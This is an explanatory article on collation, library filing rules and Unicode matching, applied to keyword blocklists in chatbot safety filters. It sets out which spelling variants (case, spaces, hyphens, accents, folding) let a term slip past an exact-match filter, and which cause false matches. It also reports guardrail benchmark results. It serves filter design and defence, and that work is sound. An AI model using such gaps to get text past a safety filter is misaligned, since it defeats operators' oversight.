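# String Equivalence in Collation and the Gaps in Keyword-Based Chatbot Safety Filters

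## Collation, keyword filters and what it means for two strings to match

Collation is the ordering of text by fixed rules, as in a dictionary, a telephone directory or the index of a book. The rules determine which of two entries comes first and which differences in writing are ignored. Dictionaries usually sort capital and small letters alike, and many file "car park" as if it had no space. Entries that differ only in ignored ways share one place in the order.

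Keyword filters raise the same problem. Some chatbot operators keep a blocklist of terms that trigger a filter when they appear in a message. If the list contains "car park" and a user types "Car Park", whether the filter triggers depends on its rule for when two strings match. That rule may differ from the dictionary's and from the judgement of anyone who reads the message.

### Strings and code points

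Computers store text as strings. A string is a sequence of characters, and each character has a number. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a working draft from the consortium that writes technical standards for the web, uses the term "code point" for the number that Unicode, the common character standard, gives to a character. Small "c" is code point 99, capital "C" is 67 and the space is 32. Three ways of writing one phrase therefore give three different sequences:

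| String | Code points |
|---|---|
| car park | 99 97 114 32 112 97 114 107 |
| Car Park | 67 97 114 32 80 97 114 107 |
| carpark | 99 97 114 112 97 114 107 |

Most people would read "Car Park", "car park" and "carpark" as the same phrase. A program that compares their character codes one by one finds that "Car Park" differs from "car park" in two places and that "carpark" is one code shorter. W3C calls this comparison case-sensitive matching, and it is the simplest rule a filter can use.

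Different sequences of code points can look identical on screen. The letter Å has its own code point, the angstrom sign has another, and a plain A followed by a combining ring also produces the letter. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Collation Algorithm* (2023), a specification for sorting text in any script, requires software to sort all three alike because they represent essentially the same text.

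### Where the filter sits

A chatbot consists of a language model, which is a program trained on text to produce replies, and the software around it. An operator can place a filter to check the user's prompt before it reaches the model and another to check the model's reply before it reaches the user.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such filters with Bedrock, its service for running models. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks the prompt against all the operator's policies in parallel. If a policy blocks the prompt, the user receives a preset message and the service discards the model's run. If the prompt passes, the service then checks the model's response. A blocklist is one of several policies available. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists word filters, labelled "exact match", alongside filters for broad categories of harmful content, topics the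 operator wants to avoid and personal data.

Other systems arrange the checks a little differently. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a program named Guard that carries all traffic between user and model and filters prompts and replies independently. When a reply fails a check, Guard can return a fixed text, or it can send the model an internal request to repair the reply and check the revision before delivering it. The system in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) scores each prompt for harmfulness instead of using a word list for its main check. It blocks prompts with high scores and reviews the model's reply only when the prompt's score falls in a middle range.

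A blocklist fails when it lets through a term that the reader recognises, whether that reader is the model receiving a prompt or the person receiving a reply. The model and the person may not recognise the same terms. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a machine can always tell two different character sequences apart, while people may find it very hard.

### Ties in an ordering

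A collation determines which of two strings comes first, or that neither does. The notation A ≤ B means that A does not come after B. At least one of A ≤ B and B ≤ A always holds, and if A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C. These properties allow two different strings to tie, meaning that both A ≤ B and B ≤ A hold.

Ties form an equivalence relation. Every string ties with itself. If A ties with B, then B ties with A. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. These properties divide all strings into separate groups, and the collation treats the members of a group as equal. Under a collation that ignores only case, "car park", "Car Park" and "CAR PARK" belong to one group and "carpark" belongs to another. If the collation also ignores spaces, the two groups merge. Software often finds ties by computing a sort key for each string, which is a sequence of numbers derived from it, and checking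 whether two keys are equal.

Users mostly want such ties, although a collation could easily remove them with a final rule that separates any strings still tied. The Unicode Consortium discusses a comparison of this sort, in which only strings that represent essentially the same text are equal, and calls this "not a particularly useful property". Users want ties in searching too, and under the specification, searching should behave consistently with sorting. Swedish traditionally sorts "v" and "w" as the same base letter, so a loose search in Swedish should find words with either, which an English reader would not expect. Whether two strings are equal therefore depends on the chosen collation as well as the strings.

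Search engines rely on the same kind of grouping. Stanford NLP's *Normalization (equivalence classing of terms)*, a page of an information retrieval textbook, gives the example of a user who searches for "USA" and hopes to find documents that contain "U.S.A." The standard remedy is to put both strings in one equivalence class, so that a query for one also finds documents that contain the other.

### Misses and false matches

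Two relations between strings let us say exactly when a blocklist goes wrong. Let R hold when the reader, whether a person or a model, takes both strings as the same term, and let F hold when the filter treats them as the same. R covers different spellings of a term but not synonyms. A reader knows that "parking lot" is American English for "car park", but takes it as a different term.

Now let b be a term on the blocklist and s a string in a message. There are two ways to fail:

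- The string s is a miss if R holds between s and b but F does not. The reader sees the listed term and the filter does not match it.
- The string s is a false match if F holds between s and b but R does not. The filter matches something that the reader would not take for the listed term.

A filter therefore has no misses only if F includes every pair in R that involves a listed term. Pairs of unlisted strings are irrelevant, so whether "tea pot" equals "teapot" does not matter for a filter that lists only "car park". An operator can add pairs to F by loosening the comparison rule or by adding spellings to a term's entry.

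This example compares a blocklist's single entry, "car park", with four strings under three rules. The exact rule compares code points directly. The case-insensitive rule adds 32 to every code point from 65 to 90 before comparing, which turns the capitals A to Z into small letters. The third rule converts capitals in the same way and also deletes spaces.

| String | Reader takes it as "car park" | Exact | Case-insensitive | Ignoring case and spaces |
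|---|---|---|---|---|
| car park | yes | match | match | match |
| Car Park | yes | miss | match | match |
| carpark | yes | miss | miss | match |
| carp ark | no | no match | no match | false match |

The exact filter misses two of the three spellings. Ignoring case lets it match "Car Park", since C (67) becomes c (99) and P (80) becomes p (112), but not "carpark", which has no space. Deleting spaces lets it match "carpark" too, but also makes "carp ark" equal to the listed term. Few people will ever write "carp ark", but the same rule equates "no table" with "notable".

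"Case-insensitive" can describe more than one rule. The rule in the table handles only the 26 unaccented capitals. W3C distinguishes it from a wider rule that uses Unicode's full case folding, which maps capital and small forms to one form before comparison. W3C's *String Searching* (2026), a draft note on features such as a browser's "find" command, recommends the wider rule as the default. Full folding turns the German letter ß into "ss", so "Straße" matches "STRASSE". It also gives "Maße" (measurements) and "Masse" (mass) the same form, which doesn't show which word the writer meant. Full folding still misses some matches. Turkish pairs the capital I with a dotless small ı, so a search for ILIK under Unicode's default rule fails to find the Turkish word ılık.

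### What happens when F grows

A miss is a pair in R that lies outside F, and a false match is a pair in F that lies outside R. If an operator adds pairs to F without removing any, the change can remove misses and create false matches, but it cannot create misses or remove false matches. A filter that matches nothing makes no false matches, while a filter that treats all strings as equal has no misses but blocks every message.

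Some fixes do no harm, such as adding "carpark" to the list as a second spelling, which removes a miss. The harm comes from general rules, which an operator adopts for the sake of one term but which then apply to the whole list. *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, a set of lecture slides from Hacettepe University, gives examples. Ignoring case merges "Fed", the American central bank, with "fed", and the acronym "SAIL" with "sail". For years the top Google result for "C.A.T." was about cats instead of the company Caterpillar, the expected result.

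Rules can also combine badly. If "U.S." is on a blocklist, a rule that deletes full stops makes it match "US", as the operator wants. A rule that ignores case, perhaps added because of "Car Park", makes "US" match "us". Together the rules make "us" match "U.S.", which no reader would confuse. Each rule's match is reasonable because "US" can stand for the country or, in a heading such as "CONTACT US", be the pronoun. R can therefore hold between "us" and "US" and between "US" and "U.S." without holding between "us" and "U.S.". But a filter that reduces each string to a standard form and compares the results must match the third pair if it matches the first two.

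The Unicode Consortium accepts this drawback in its test for strings that look alike. The test computes a "skeleton" for each string and treats two strings as confusable if their skeletons are equal. If A is confusable with B and B with C, the test must therefore count A as confusable with C, however little they resemble each other. The Consortium acknowledges in the specification that the test may in some cases be "overly inclusive". A measure of how similar two characters look would be more discriminating, but it would need far more computation and better data.

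F does not have to be an equivalence. For text search, W3C recommends that a term typed without accents should find accented text, while a term typed with accents should find only text that has them. A search for "cote" then finds "côte", but not the reverse. The definitions of miss and false match still work if F runs in one direction, from the listed term to the string in the message. False matches are more serious in filtering than in search, because someone using a "find" command can quickly skip an unwanted result, while a filter may stop a harmless message altogether.

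Filters without a word list also make both kinds of error, but their errors are about whether a text is harmful, not whether it contains a term. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the prompt check blocked 517 of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, it blocked 181 of 200 unsafe prompts and 24 harmless ones.

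### What collation can and cannot tell about a filter

Collation rules are useful here because they list spelling variations that a filter may fail to cover. Over a long time, compilers of dictionaries and directories, and later the writers of software standards, have recorded the variations that their users would rather ignore. Collation does not cause any of the filter failures described above, since a filter need not use a collation at all.

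The catalogue is only a guide to R. Two strings can tie even though readers distinguish them. For example, any collation that ignores case treats "Polish" (the nationality) and "polish" (for shoes) as equal. Readers can also recognise a term in a string that no ordinary collation ties to it, such as "car prak", a typing error for "car park". Closeness in the sort order is an even weaker guide, since "carp" and "carpark" may be adjacent in a word list although they share only four letters and are unrelated in meaning.

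A correct match also does not show what a message means. The Jev study counted the model's refusals with a keyword detector, which recorded a refusal where the model had given a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. The error was in interpretation, and a better rule for comparing strings would not necessarily have prevented it.

The question about deployed filters is therefore narrower than whether they identify harmful text. Among the strings that some established collation treats as equal to a listed term, and that a person or a model would read as that term, which ones does the filter's own rule fail to match, and how many false matches would including them add?

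## How filing rules treat spaces, abbreviations and numerals

Filing rules set the order of entries in a catalogue, index or directory. An entry's heading is the wording that determines its place. Most rule books ignore capitals, but they differ on spaces, abbreviations and numerals, so two strings treated as equal in one list can be pages apart in another.

### Spaces and punctuation

Letter-by-letter order ignores spaces, so "car park" sorts as if it were "carpark". Word-by-word order treats a space as a character that comes before "a". Librarians call this "nothing before something", and it puts every heading that begins with the separate word "car" ahead of "carbon". Here is one list sorted both ways, with ties on the same line:

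| Letter-by-letter | Word-by-word |
|---|---|
| carbon | car hire |
| car hire | car park, car-park |
| carp | carbon |
| car park, car-park, carpark | carp |
| carpet | carpark |
| | carpet |

Both columns treat a hyphen as a space, a rule from *Guidelines for Alphabetical Arrangement of Letters and Sorting of Numerals* (Wellisch, 1999). This report, known as TR03, was published by the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American standards body for libraries and publishers. Wellisch prefers word-by-word order, which library catalogues have traditionally used, because it keeps headings with the same first word together. Dictionaries mostly use letter-by-letter order because it keeps "ground water", "ground-water" and "groundwater" together. TR03 doesn't recommend letter-by-letter order but allows it where keeping variant spellings together is important, as it usually is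 for a blocklist operator.

The choice of filing method can move an entry a long way. In a list of 20 headings that Wellisch sorts by both methods, "N. E. Zenith Co." comes first when filed word by word and last when filed letter by letter. In *Alphabetization*, a survey of ordering practice, Korwin and Lund (2019) warn that readers who don't find an entry where they expect it may assume the index lacks it.

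TR03 treats hyphens, dashes and slashes as spaces and ignores full stops, commas, apostrophes, brackets and most other marks. In word-by-word order, "car/park" therefore sorts the same as "car park", but "car.park" sorts the same as "carpark". In Wellisch's example list, "A B C" appears near the start of the letter A and "A.B.C." much further on, just before "abdomen". Ignoring apostrophes also makes "we'll" sort the same as "well", which matters little in an index but would be a false match in a filter.

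Even the simple rules have to be programmed. The Open Library Foundation compared a library system with TR03 rule by rule. One version of its checklist lists the treatment of double spaces as implemented and the treatment of hyphens as not implemented.

### Abbreviations and names

Some lists file an abbreviation as if it were written out. The older rules of the American Library Association (ALA), last revised in 1968, did this for "St." and for the Scottish and Irish name prefixes "Mc" and "M'", which they filed as "Mac". The ALA's 1980 rules file all of these as spelled. The American Library Association's *Filing Rules*, an online guide, sorts the same five names under each set:

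| 1968 rules | 1980 rules |
|---|---|
| MacDonald, David | MacDonald, David |
| McDonald, Ronald | MacDonegan, Steven |
| McDonegan, Cecelia | Macomber, Debbie |
| MacDonegan, Steven | McDonald, Ronald |
| Macomber, Debbie | McDonegan, Cecelia |

The 1968 rules treat "MacDonald" and "McDonald" as the same surname, so entries are ordered by forename and David precedes Ronald. Under the 1980 rules, the two spellings file separately, with Macomber between them. The position of "St. Louis Arch" also changes. The 1968 rules place it between "Saint, Eva Marie" and "Saint Nicholas visits at Christmas", while the 1980 rules place it after "Spelling bees in history".

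The American Library Association's *ALA filing rules* (1980) call this the "file-as-is" principle. Sources disagree about how the rules handle spaces. The ALA's guide describes the rules as letter-by-letter, while Korwin and Lund describe them as word-by-word. The guide's own example supports Korwin and Lund, because it lists "St. Louis Arch" first, then "Ste. Genevieve Palace", then "Stinson lectures". Letter-by-letter order would put St. Louis last, because "stl" comes after "ste" and "sti".

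TR03 also files abbreviations as written. In its list, "Doctor Zhivago" comes before "doxology" and "Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde" comes after it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allowed more choice. ISO's *Documentation* (1983), a standard on filing principles, calls for libraries to file headings as they appear, but permits departures if users are told about them, for example by a printed note that "Mc" is filed as "Mac". ISO's *Documentation* (1985), a model set of rules based on those principles, instead keeps the two separate and refers readers from "Mac" to "Mc".

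### Initial articles

Many lists ignore an opening "The" or "A" when sorting. *The Shining* then comes before *Sunset Boulevard*, as if its title were "Shining". A list that counts the article puts the film under T, after *Sunset Boulevard*.

TR03 keeps the article. A library that wants a different order has to rewrite the heading, for example as "Man, The". According to Wellisch, the disadvantages are that a person has to make the change and that removing an article can distort a title's meaning. The 1983 ISO standard leaves the words in place and lets the cataloguer mark words to skip, such as the "La" in "La France contemporaine".

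The mark is necessary because spelling alone doesn't identify an article. Wellisch's list includes "A man", where "A" is an article, and "A la mode" and "A 99", where it is not. "Die" is an article in the name of the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and a verb in the film title *Die Hard*. A rule that always skipped "die" would file the film under "Hard".

### Numerals

Numerals can be filed by value or as the words a reader would say. In the second kind of list, "1776" goes under "seventeen seventy-six", and "24 heures du Mans", the name of a French motor race, goes under "vingt-quatre", the French for twenty-four:

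| Numerals as words | Numerals by value |
|---|---|
| carbon | 24 heures du Mans |
| 1776 | 1776 |
| sextant | carbon |
| 24 heures du Mans | sextant |
| voyage | voyage |

TR03 requires the order on the right, with numerals before letters and in numerical order. This places "1984" far from "Nineteen Eighty-four", although many readers would take them as the same title. Comparing one character at a time would give a third order, with 1776 before 24 because 1 comes before 2. The ISO standard avoids this by treating a whole number, such as 10, as a single character for filing.

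TR03 needs two exceptions to file numerals by value, one of which concerns the decimal point. TR03 normally ignores punctuation inside numbers, so "5000", "5,000" and "5.000" file as equal. This works for the French heading "5.000 kilomètres dans le sud", where the point separates thousands, but it would turn the number in "3.1416 and all that" into 31,416. Wellisch notes that decimal fractions may need human intervention for this reason.

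The other exception is for Roman numerals. A computer can't tell whether LIV is the number 54 or the word "liv", so a person has to tag it. Wellisch lists "XX century encyclopedia" among the numerals, just before "20 funny stories", but "XX rated movies" under the letter X. Both headings begin with "XX", so only a reader who understands the words that follow can tell them apart.

Digits can also stand for letters, as in the film title *Se7en*. A list that files titles as readers understand them treats it as "Seven", while one that files them as written puts it before "sea", because numerals precede letters. Spelling out every numeral would produce "Sesevenen", so a rule for such titles first has to distinguish digits used as letters from digits used as numbers.

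### Why libraries gave up rules that depend on meaning

A clerk who files "St. Louis" under "Saint" uses knowledge that is not in the heading. Perreault's *Approaches to Library Filing by Computer*, an early discussion of the problem, distinguishes an order based on the form of headings from one based on their meaning. A computer can produce the first by comparing characters, but it cannot produce the second by itself, because words and punctuation marks are ambiguous and, as Perreault puts it, the computer "knows" nothing.

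Filers needed a great deal of such knowledge to apply the old rules. Hopkins (1992), in *ALA Filing Rules for Abbreviations*, a post to a librarians' mailing list, recalls that the rules separated persons, places and things, and had special arrangements for popes and English sovereigns. Hopkins, who had served on the ALA committee that wrote the 1980 rules, writes that these exceptions made the earlier rules "a nightmare to apply in computer displays". The committee changed "file as it was meant" to "file as it is", and a 50-page pamphlet replaced a book of several hundred pages.

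Public confusion was another reason, besides computers. Wellisch blames exceptions and arrangements by meaning for people's failure to find entries in catalogues and even in telephone directories. The 1985 ISO rules are kept simple because people with very different skills may have to apply them, even though this may separate related material. Gunnarson (1992) reports in *ALA Filing Rules for Abbreviations*, from the same mailing list, that the library of Worcester Polytechnic Institute moved its periodicals from ALA order to plain dictionary order. Gunnarson was replying to a librarian who was considering the same change, partly because the ALA system caused confusion and partly to match the library's computerised sources.

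Perreault points out that when all the "Mac" names file together, readers can find McClare, MacClennan and M'Clore without knowing how each prefix is spelled. With the change to filing as written, they lose that help. Perreault thought that libraries could keep it if cataloguers tagged each part of a heading with its function, so that a computer could sort by the tags. The program still wouldn't interpret meaning, but a person would have recorded the relevant part of it beforehand.

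Some libraries did keep arrangements of this kind. Korwin and Lund reproduce an example from the Library of Congress's rules, also published in 1980, in which headings that begin with "George" follow the order person, place, corporate body, subject, title. A town in Arizona called George therefore precedes a motor boat called George. NISO's members couldn't agree on adopting the TR03 rules as a national standard, so the rules were published as a non-binding technical report.

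Cataloguers could also connect variant spellings without changing the filing order by giving one book several entries. The Library of Congress had guidelines for extra title entries in alternative forms, with separate headings for abbreviations, ampersands, Arabic numbers, dates, Roman numerals and spelled-out forms. The Cataloging Service Bulletin (1997) lists similar pairs in its guidance on journal title changes, including hyphenated and unhyphenated words, and numbers and their spelled-out forms. An extra entry works like adding "carpark" to a blocklist as a second spelling of "car park", in that someone decides what one heading means and the decision applies only to that heading.

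### One abbreviation, two readings

A general rule for expanding abbreviations has the same problem as the rules that together made "us" match "U.S." "St." means "Saint" in "St. Louis" and "Street" in "Church St." If a collation ties "St." with both words, it must also tie "Saint" with "Street" and "Church Saint" with "Church Street", and readers would accept neither match.

The trouble is that "can stand for the same thing" is not an equivalence. Let M(s) be the set of full forms that a string s can stand for:

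- M("St.") = {Saint, Street}
- M("Saint") = {Saint}
- M("Street") = {Street}

Two strings are compatible if they share at least one possible reading. "St." is compatible with both "Saint" and "Street", but "Saint" and "Street" are not compatible with each other. Compatibility is therefore not transitive, so no sort key can reproduce it, because equality between sort keys is always transitive.

The difficulty disappears if a function e uses the surrounding text to assign each occurrence of a string exactly one full form. For the "St." in "St. Louis", e gives "Saint", and for the one in "Church St.", it gives "Street". Two occurrences then count as equal when e gives them the same full form. This relation is transitive because identity of full forms is transitive. But it is an equivalence between occurrences, not between strings, since "St." belongs to one group in "St. Louis" and to another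 in "Church St."

A rule based only on the string cannot reliably distinguish "St." meaning "Street" from "St." meaning "Saint". Suppose a blocklist contains "Church Street". A filter that leaves "St." unchanged misses "Church St.", and so does one that always expands "St." to "Saint". A filter that treats "St." as equivalent to both words matches "Church St." but also "Church Saint". The operator can avoid these errors by listing "Church St." as a second spelling, but a filter that ignores case would still find "church St." in "the church St. Augustine founded".

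Numerals have more readings than most abbreviations. "1776" can be spelled out in at least four ways:

| Reading | Spelled out |
|---|---|
| Year | seventeen seventy-six |
| Quantity | one thousand seven hundred and seventy-six |
| String of digits, as in a door code | one seven seven six |
| Quantity, in French | mille sept cent soixante-seize |

A collation that ties "1776" with its spelled-out forms in English and French must also tie those forms with one another. The English and French phrases then count as equal, although they are translations rather than spelling variants. Likewise, if "24" ties with both "twenty-four" and "vingt-quatre", those two words tie with each other.

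TR03's own examples show that a numeral can be read in more than one way. The rule calls for arithmetical order, yet Wellisch's list puts "007 James Bond" before "2 kinetic sculptors", although 007 as a quantity is seven and belongs after two. As a code name, 007 has no value to compare, and the list also has an entry for it in words, "Double O Seven, James Bond". The number "5.000" is also ambiguous. It equals 5000 in the French heading and 5 in an English table of measurements, so a rule that accepted both readings everywhere would make 5 equal 5000.

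Equivalences from different conventions can also form a chain. In the title *Se7en*, 7 stands for v. The letter v equals V when case is ignored, and V is the Roman numeral for 5. A collation that applied all three rules regardless of context would make 7 equal 5, although each rule is correct in some contexts.

Computer sorting standards do not choose between these readings. A draft of the ISO/IEC standard for ordering strings describes a method that works "independently of context". Such a method can ignore the space in "car park", but a person or another program has to expand "St." before the comparison begins.

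## How the Unicode Collation Algorithm decides that two strings are equal

The Unicode Collation Algorithm uses a table of weights to compute a sort key for each string, and treats two strings as equal when their keys are equal. Its settings determine which differences the keys record, so one program can treat "carpark" and "car park" as equal while another treats them as different, even if both follow the standard.

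The Unicode Consortium supplies a default table that covers every character. It also maintains the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), a collection of language data that includes a modified version of the table. According to the Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026), every major operating system and browser uses CLDR data. ICU (International Components for Unicode) is the Consortium's software library and implements the algorithm.

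### From string to sort key

The algorithm has four steps. It first normalises each string by rewriting it in a standard form called Normalization Form D (NFD), which splits an accented letter into a plain letter and a separate accent. For example, "cáb" becomes four characters: c, a, an acute accent and b.

In the second step, the algorithm looks up each character's collation element, which is a list of weights. The primary weight usually represents the base letter, the secondary weight represents accents, and the tertiary weight represents case and similar variants. The hexadecimal (base 16) weights below come from a worked example by the Unicode Consortium, and the real values change between versions.

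| Character | Primary | Secondary | Tertiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 06D9 | 0020 | 0002 |
| b | 06EE | 0020 | 0002 |
| c | 0706 | 0020 | 0002 |
| C | 0706 | 0020 | 0008 |
| d | 0712 | 0020 | 0002 |
| acute accent | 0000 | 0021 | 0002 |

The letters c and C differ only in their tertiary weights. An accent has a primary weight of zero, so the algorithm ignores it at the first level. Control codes and many invisible formatting characters have zero weights at every level, so they add nothing to the sort key.

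The third step forms the sort key. The algorithm lists all the non-zero primary weights in the string, then the non-zero secondary weights, then the non-zero tertiary weights, with 0000 as a separator between levels. To read a key from this table, go along the row and put 0000 between the columns:

| String | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cab | 0706 06D9 06EE | 0020 0020 0020 | 0002 0002 0002 |
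| Cab | 0706 06D9 06EE | 0020 0020 0020 | 0008 0002 0002 |
| cáb | 0706 06D9 06EE | 0020 0020 0021 0020 | 0002 0002 0002 0002 |
| dab | 0712 06D9 06EE | 0020 0020 0020 | 0002 0002 0002 |

Finally, the algorithm compares two keys number by number, and the first difference determines the order. "Cab" and "cab" have the same weights until level 3, where 0002 comes before 0008, so "cab" sorts first. The string "cáb" differs from both at level 2, and "dab" differs from the other three at level 1. The order is therefore cab, Cab, cáb, dab.

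Plain letters need secondary weights to show which letter an accent belongs to. In "cáb", the accent's 0021 comes after two 0020s, so the accent belongs to the second letter. If plain letters had no secondary weight, "áe" and "aé" would both have only 0021 at level 2, and their complete keys would be equal.

A few entries in the table map one character to several elements, or several characters to one. The letter "æ" has three elements, which carry the primary weight of "a", a secondary weight that marks the joined letter, and the primary weight of "e", so it equals "ae" at level 1. In Slovak, where "ch" is a separate letter after "h", the two characters share one element. The algorithm always looks for the longest match in the table, so it checks for "ch" before "c".

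Programs may take shortcuts if they get the same results. For a single comparison, processing two strings together and stopping at the first decisive difference is usually faster than building complete keys. The Unicode Consortium warns that this is hard to program correctly, and that some attempts were not transitive. Keys are faster once a program makes more than about ten comparisons per string, as a filter does when it checks one list against many messages.

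### Strength

The strength setting tells the algorithm where to stop. At strength 1, keys contain only primary weights. Strength 2 adds the secondary weights and strength 3 adds the tertiary weights. The four example strings form these groups:

| Strength | Differences that count | Equal strings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | base letters | cab = Cab = cáb; dab separate |
| 2 | base letters and accents | cab = Cab; cáb and dab separate |
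| 3 | base letters, accents and case | none |

Raising the strength can split a group of equal strings but never merge two groups. A string's key at strength 2 is the beginning of its key at strength 3, so two strings with equal keys at strength 3 also have equal keys at strength 2. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the sets of string pairs that compare equal at strengths 1, 2 and 3, then E₃ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ E₁.

When a filter compares whole strings this way, lowering the strength adds pairs to F, the filter's matching relation, so it can only remove misses and create false matches. Strength 1 equates "role" with "rôle", two spellings of one word, and "resume" with "résumé", which are usually different words in English.

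The algorithm's default is strength 3, which treats "Car Park" and "car park" as different. An operator who wants to ignore case but not accents must choose strength 2. None of the numbered strengths ignores accents but not case. Scherer's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)*, the CLDR specification, describes an extra case level for this purpose. Strength 1 with the case level on equates "cab" with "cáb" but separates both from "Cab". That equivalence is finer than E₁, but it neither contains E₂ nor lies within it.

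There is also an "identical" strength, which breaks almost all remaining ties by adding the normalised string itself to the end of the key.

### Spaces and punctuation

Spaces and punctuation marks have low primary weights. The standard calls them variable because a setting determines whether these weights count. Three treatments are available, and they give different answers for the surname "di Silva" and its variant "diSilva":

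| Setting | Treatment of the space | Strengths at which "di Silva" = "diSilva" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-ignorable | keeps its primary weight | none |
| Blanked | has zero weight at every level | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Shifted | has zero weight at levels 1 to 3 and moves its primary weight to level 4 | 1, 2 and 3, but not 4 |

Blanked and shifted therefore give the same equalities up to strength 3. The fourth level breaks ties between strings that differ only in spaces or punctuation. In the Unicode Consortium's example, a space has the fourth-level weight 0209 and every letter has FFFF. "Di Silva" and "diSilva" both start with two letters, so their fourth-level weights first differ in the third position, where the space has 0209 and the S has FFFF. At strength 4, the version with the space comes first.

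These settings correspond roughly to two library filing methods. The non-ignorable setting puts "de luge" before "death", as word-by-word order does, while the shifted setting puts "death" first, as letter-by-letter order does. Neither setting reproduces the NISO rules for word-by-word filing, which treat a hyphen as a space but ignore a full stop. Under the non-ignorable setting, "car-park", "car park" and "car.park" are all different, and under the shifted setting they are all equal.

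The algorithm's own default is shifted, but Scherer gives non-ignorable as CLDR's general default, and ICU's *Collation Customization* follows the CLDR settings. Software built on these libraries doesn't ignore spaces unless a programmer or a language's own rules change the setting. The effect on a listed term is considerable, even at strength 2, where case no longer counts:

| String compared with "car park" | Non-ignorable | Shifted |
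|---|---|---|
| Car Park | equal | equal |
| car-park | different | equal |
| carpark | different | equal |
| carp ark | different | equal |

With the usual library default, a filter that compared whole strings would miss two ordinary spellings of "car park". With the shifted setting, it would match both, but it would also wrongly match "carp ark". It would also treat "re-sign" and "resign" as equal, although they are nearly opposite in meaning when the subject is a contract.

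A second setting determines which characters are variable. In the Unicode default table, these are spaces, punctuation and most symbols, but CLDR leaves symbols out. Under Unicode's shifted default, the programming language names "C", "C++" and "C#" are all equal at strength 3. CLDR's shifted setting distinguishes "C++" from "C" because the plus sign is classed as a symbol, but still equates "C#" with "C" because # is classed as punctuation. An operator can limit the variable group to spaces, which keeps "C#" distinct from "C" and "re-sign" distinct from "resign", while "carpark" still matches "car park".

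### Normalisation and case folding

A filter can also rewrite strings and compare the results without using collation. Unicode defines two operations for this, normalisation and case folding. Comparisons made this way sometimes give different results from collation.

Unicode has four normalisation forms. Two of them, NFD and NFC, remove differences between canonically equivalent strings, such as the three encodings of Å. NFD separates letters from accents and NFC recombines them, but strings that match under one also match under the other. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, the Vietnamese letter ự, a u with a horn and a dot below, has five canonically equivalent encodings, because either mark can be part of the letter's code point or separate, and separate marks can come in either order.

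The other two forms, NFKD and NFKC, also remove compatibility differences, which concern the form of a character more than its identity. They turn the single character ﬁ into "fi", ⑵ into "(2)", and 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. Collation usually records compatibility differences at level 3, along with case. Strength 2 ignores that level, so it makes most of the same matches without a separate step, including the mistaken match between 2⁵ and 25. Neither normalization nor collation detects lookalikes in general, because similar-looking letters from different alphabets remain distinct.

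Unicode defines both full case folding, which turns ß into "ss", and simple case folding, which maps each character to a single character and leaves ß unchanged. UnicodeFYI's *Case Folding* illustrates the difference in Python, where `casefold` gives "STRASSE" and "Straße" the same form but `lower`, which only converts letters to lowercase, does not. A filter that relies on `lower` would miss one spelling if only the other were on its list.

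The next table compares the operations with collation under CLDR's non-ignorable setting:

| Pair | Full case folding | Compatibility normalisation | Collation, strength 1 | Collation, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ß and ss | equal | different | equal | different |
| æ and ae | different | different | equal | different |
| ſ (long s) and s | equal | equal | equal | different |
| ᾳ and αι | equal | different | different | different |
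| ᾳ and α | different | different | equal | different |
| ´ and a space with a combining acute accent | different | equal | different | different |

Collation at strength 1 equates "encyclopædia" with "encyclopaedia", but neither case folding nor normalisation does. Collation is stricter than case folding for ᾳ and αι. The mark under ᾳ is an iota subscript, a small Greek iota written below a vowel. It becomes a full iota in capitals, so case folding turns ᾳ into αι. Collation treats the mark as an accent with no primary weight, so it equates ᾳ with plain α at strength 1, but not with αι at any strength.

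The iota subscript also makes the order of operations important. EricSharkey (2018), in a comment archived by W3C, quotes Unicode's definition of a match that ignores case. Strings X and Y match if

NFD(fold(NFD(X))) = NFD(fold(NFD(Y))).

The inner NFD is necessary only for the iota subscript and characters that contain it. When an α carries both an iota subscript and an acute accent, the two marks can be stored in either order without changing the text. If a program folds the string before normalising it, the subscript becomes the letter iota, and an accent stored after it then belongs to the iota instead of the alpha. One order gives άι and the other gives αί, so two encodings of the same text no longer match. *Uppercasing with U+0345 in non-Greek locales* discusses the same problem when software converts Greek to capitals.

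The last row of the table concerns stand-alone accents. Compatibility normalisation turns the character ´ into a space followed by a combining accent. The collation table gives ´ a primary weight different from that of a space, so when spaces are non-ignorable, ´ differs from its normalised form at level 1. A filter that applies compatibility normalisation before collation can therefore produce different results from one that uses collation alone.

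### Rules for particular languages

Which letters count as the same can differ between languages that share an alphabet. CLDR therefore provides changes to the default table, called tailorings, for individual languages. A tailoring can add a letter, move one, or make a difference count at another level. In most languages that use the Latin alphabet, ø is a variant of o, but in Danish and Norwegian it is a separate letter after z. At strength 1, "Søren" can therefore equal "Soren" in an English list but not in a Danish one.

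One language may need more than one collation. German dictionaries sort ü with u, while German telephone directories sort it as "ue". At strength 1, the dictionary collation therefore equates "Müller" only with "Muller", and the telephone-directory collation equates it only with "Mueller", although a German reader might accept "Mueller" as the same name in either list. ICU gives a Danish rule that treats w as a variant of v at level 3, the level for case, so strength 2 ignores the difference between v and w just as it ignores case.

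Turkish has a dotted i as well as the dotless ı that it pairs with I, and the capital of the dotted letter is İ. At strength 1, the general and Turkish collations group the four characters differently:

| Collation | Equal characters |
|---|---|
| CLDR general | i = I = İ; ı separate |
| CLDR Turkish | ı = I; i = İ |

Like default case folding, the general collation matches "ILIK" with "ilik" (buttonhole) rather than "ılık" (lukewarm). The Turkish collation corrects this but treats the English words "PARKING" and "parking" as different. Case folding has an optional Turkish rule with the same effect. An operator whose users write in both languages can't avoid both errors with one setting, and a single capitalised word may not show which language it is in.

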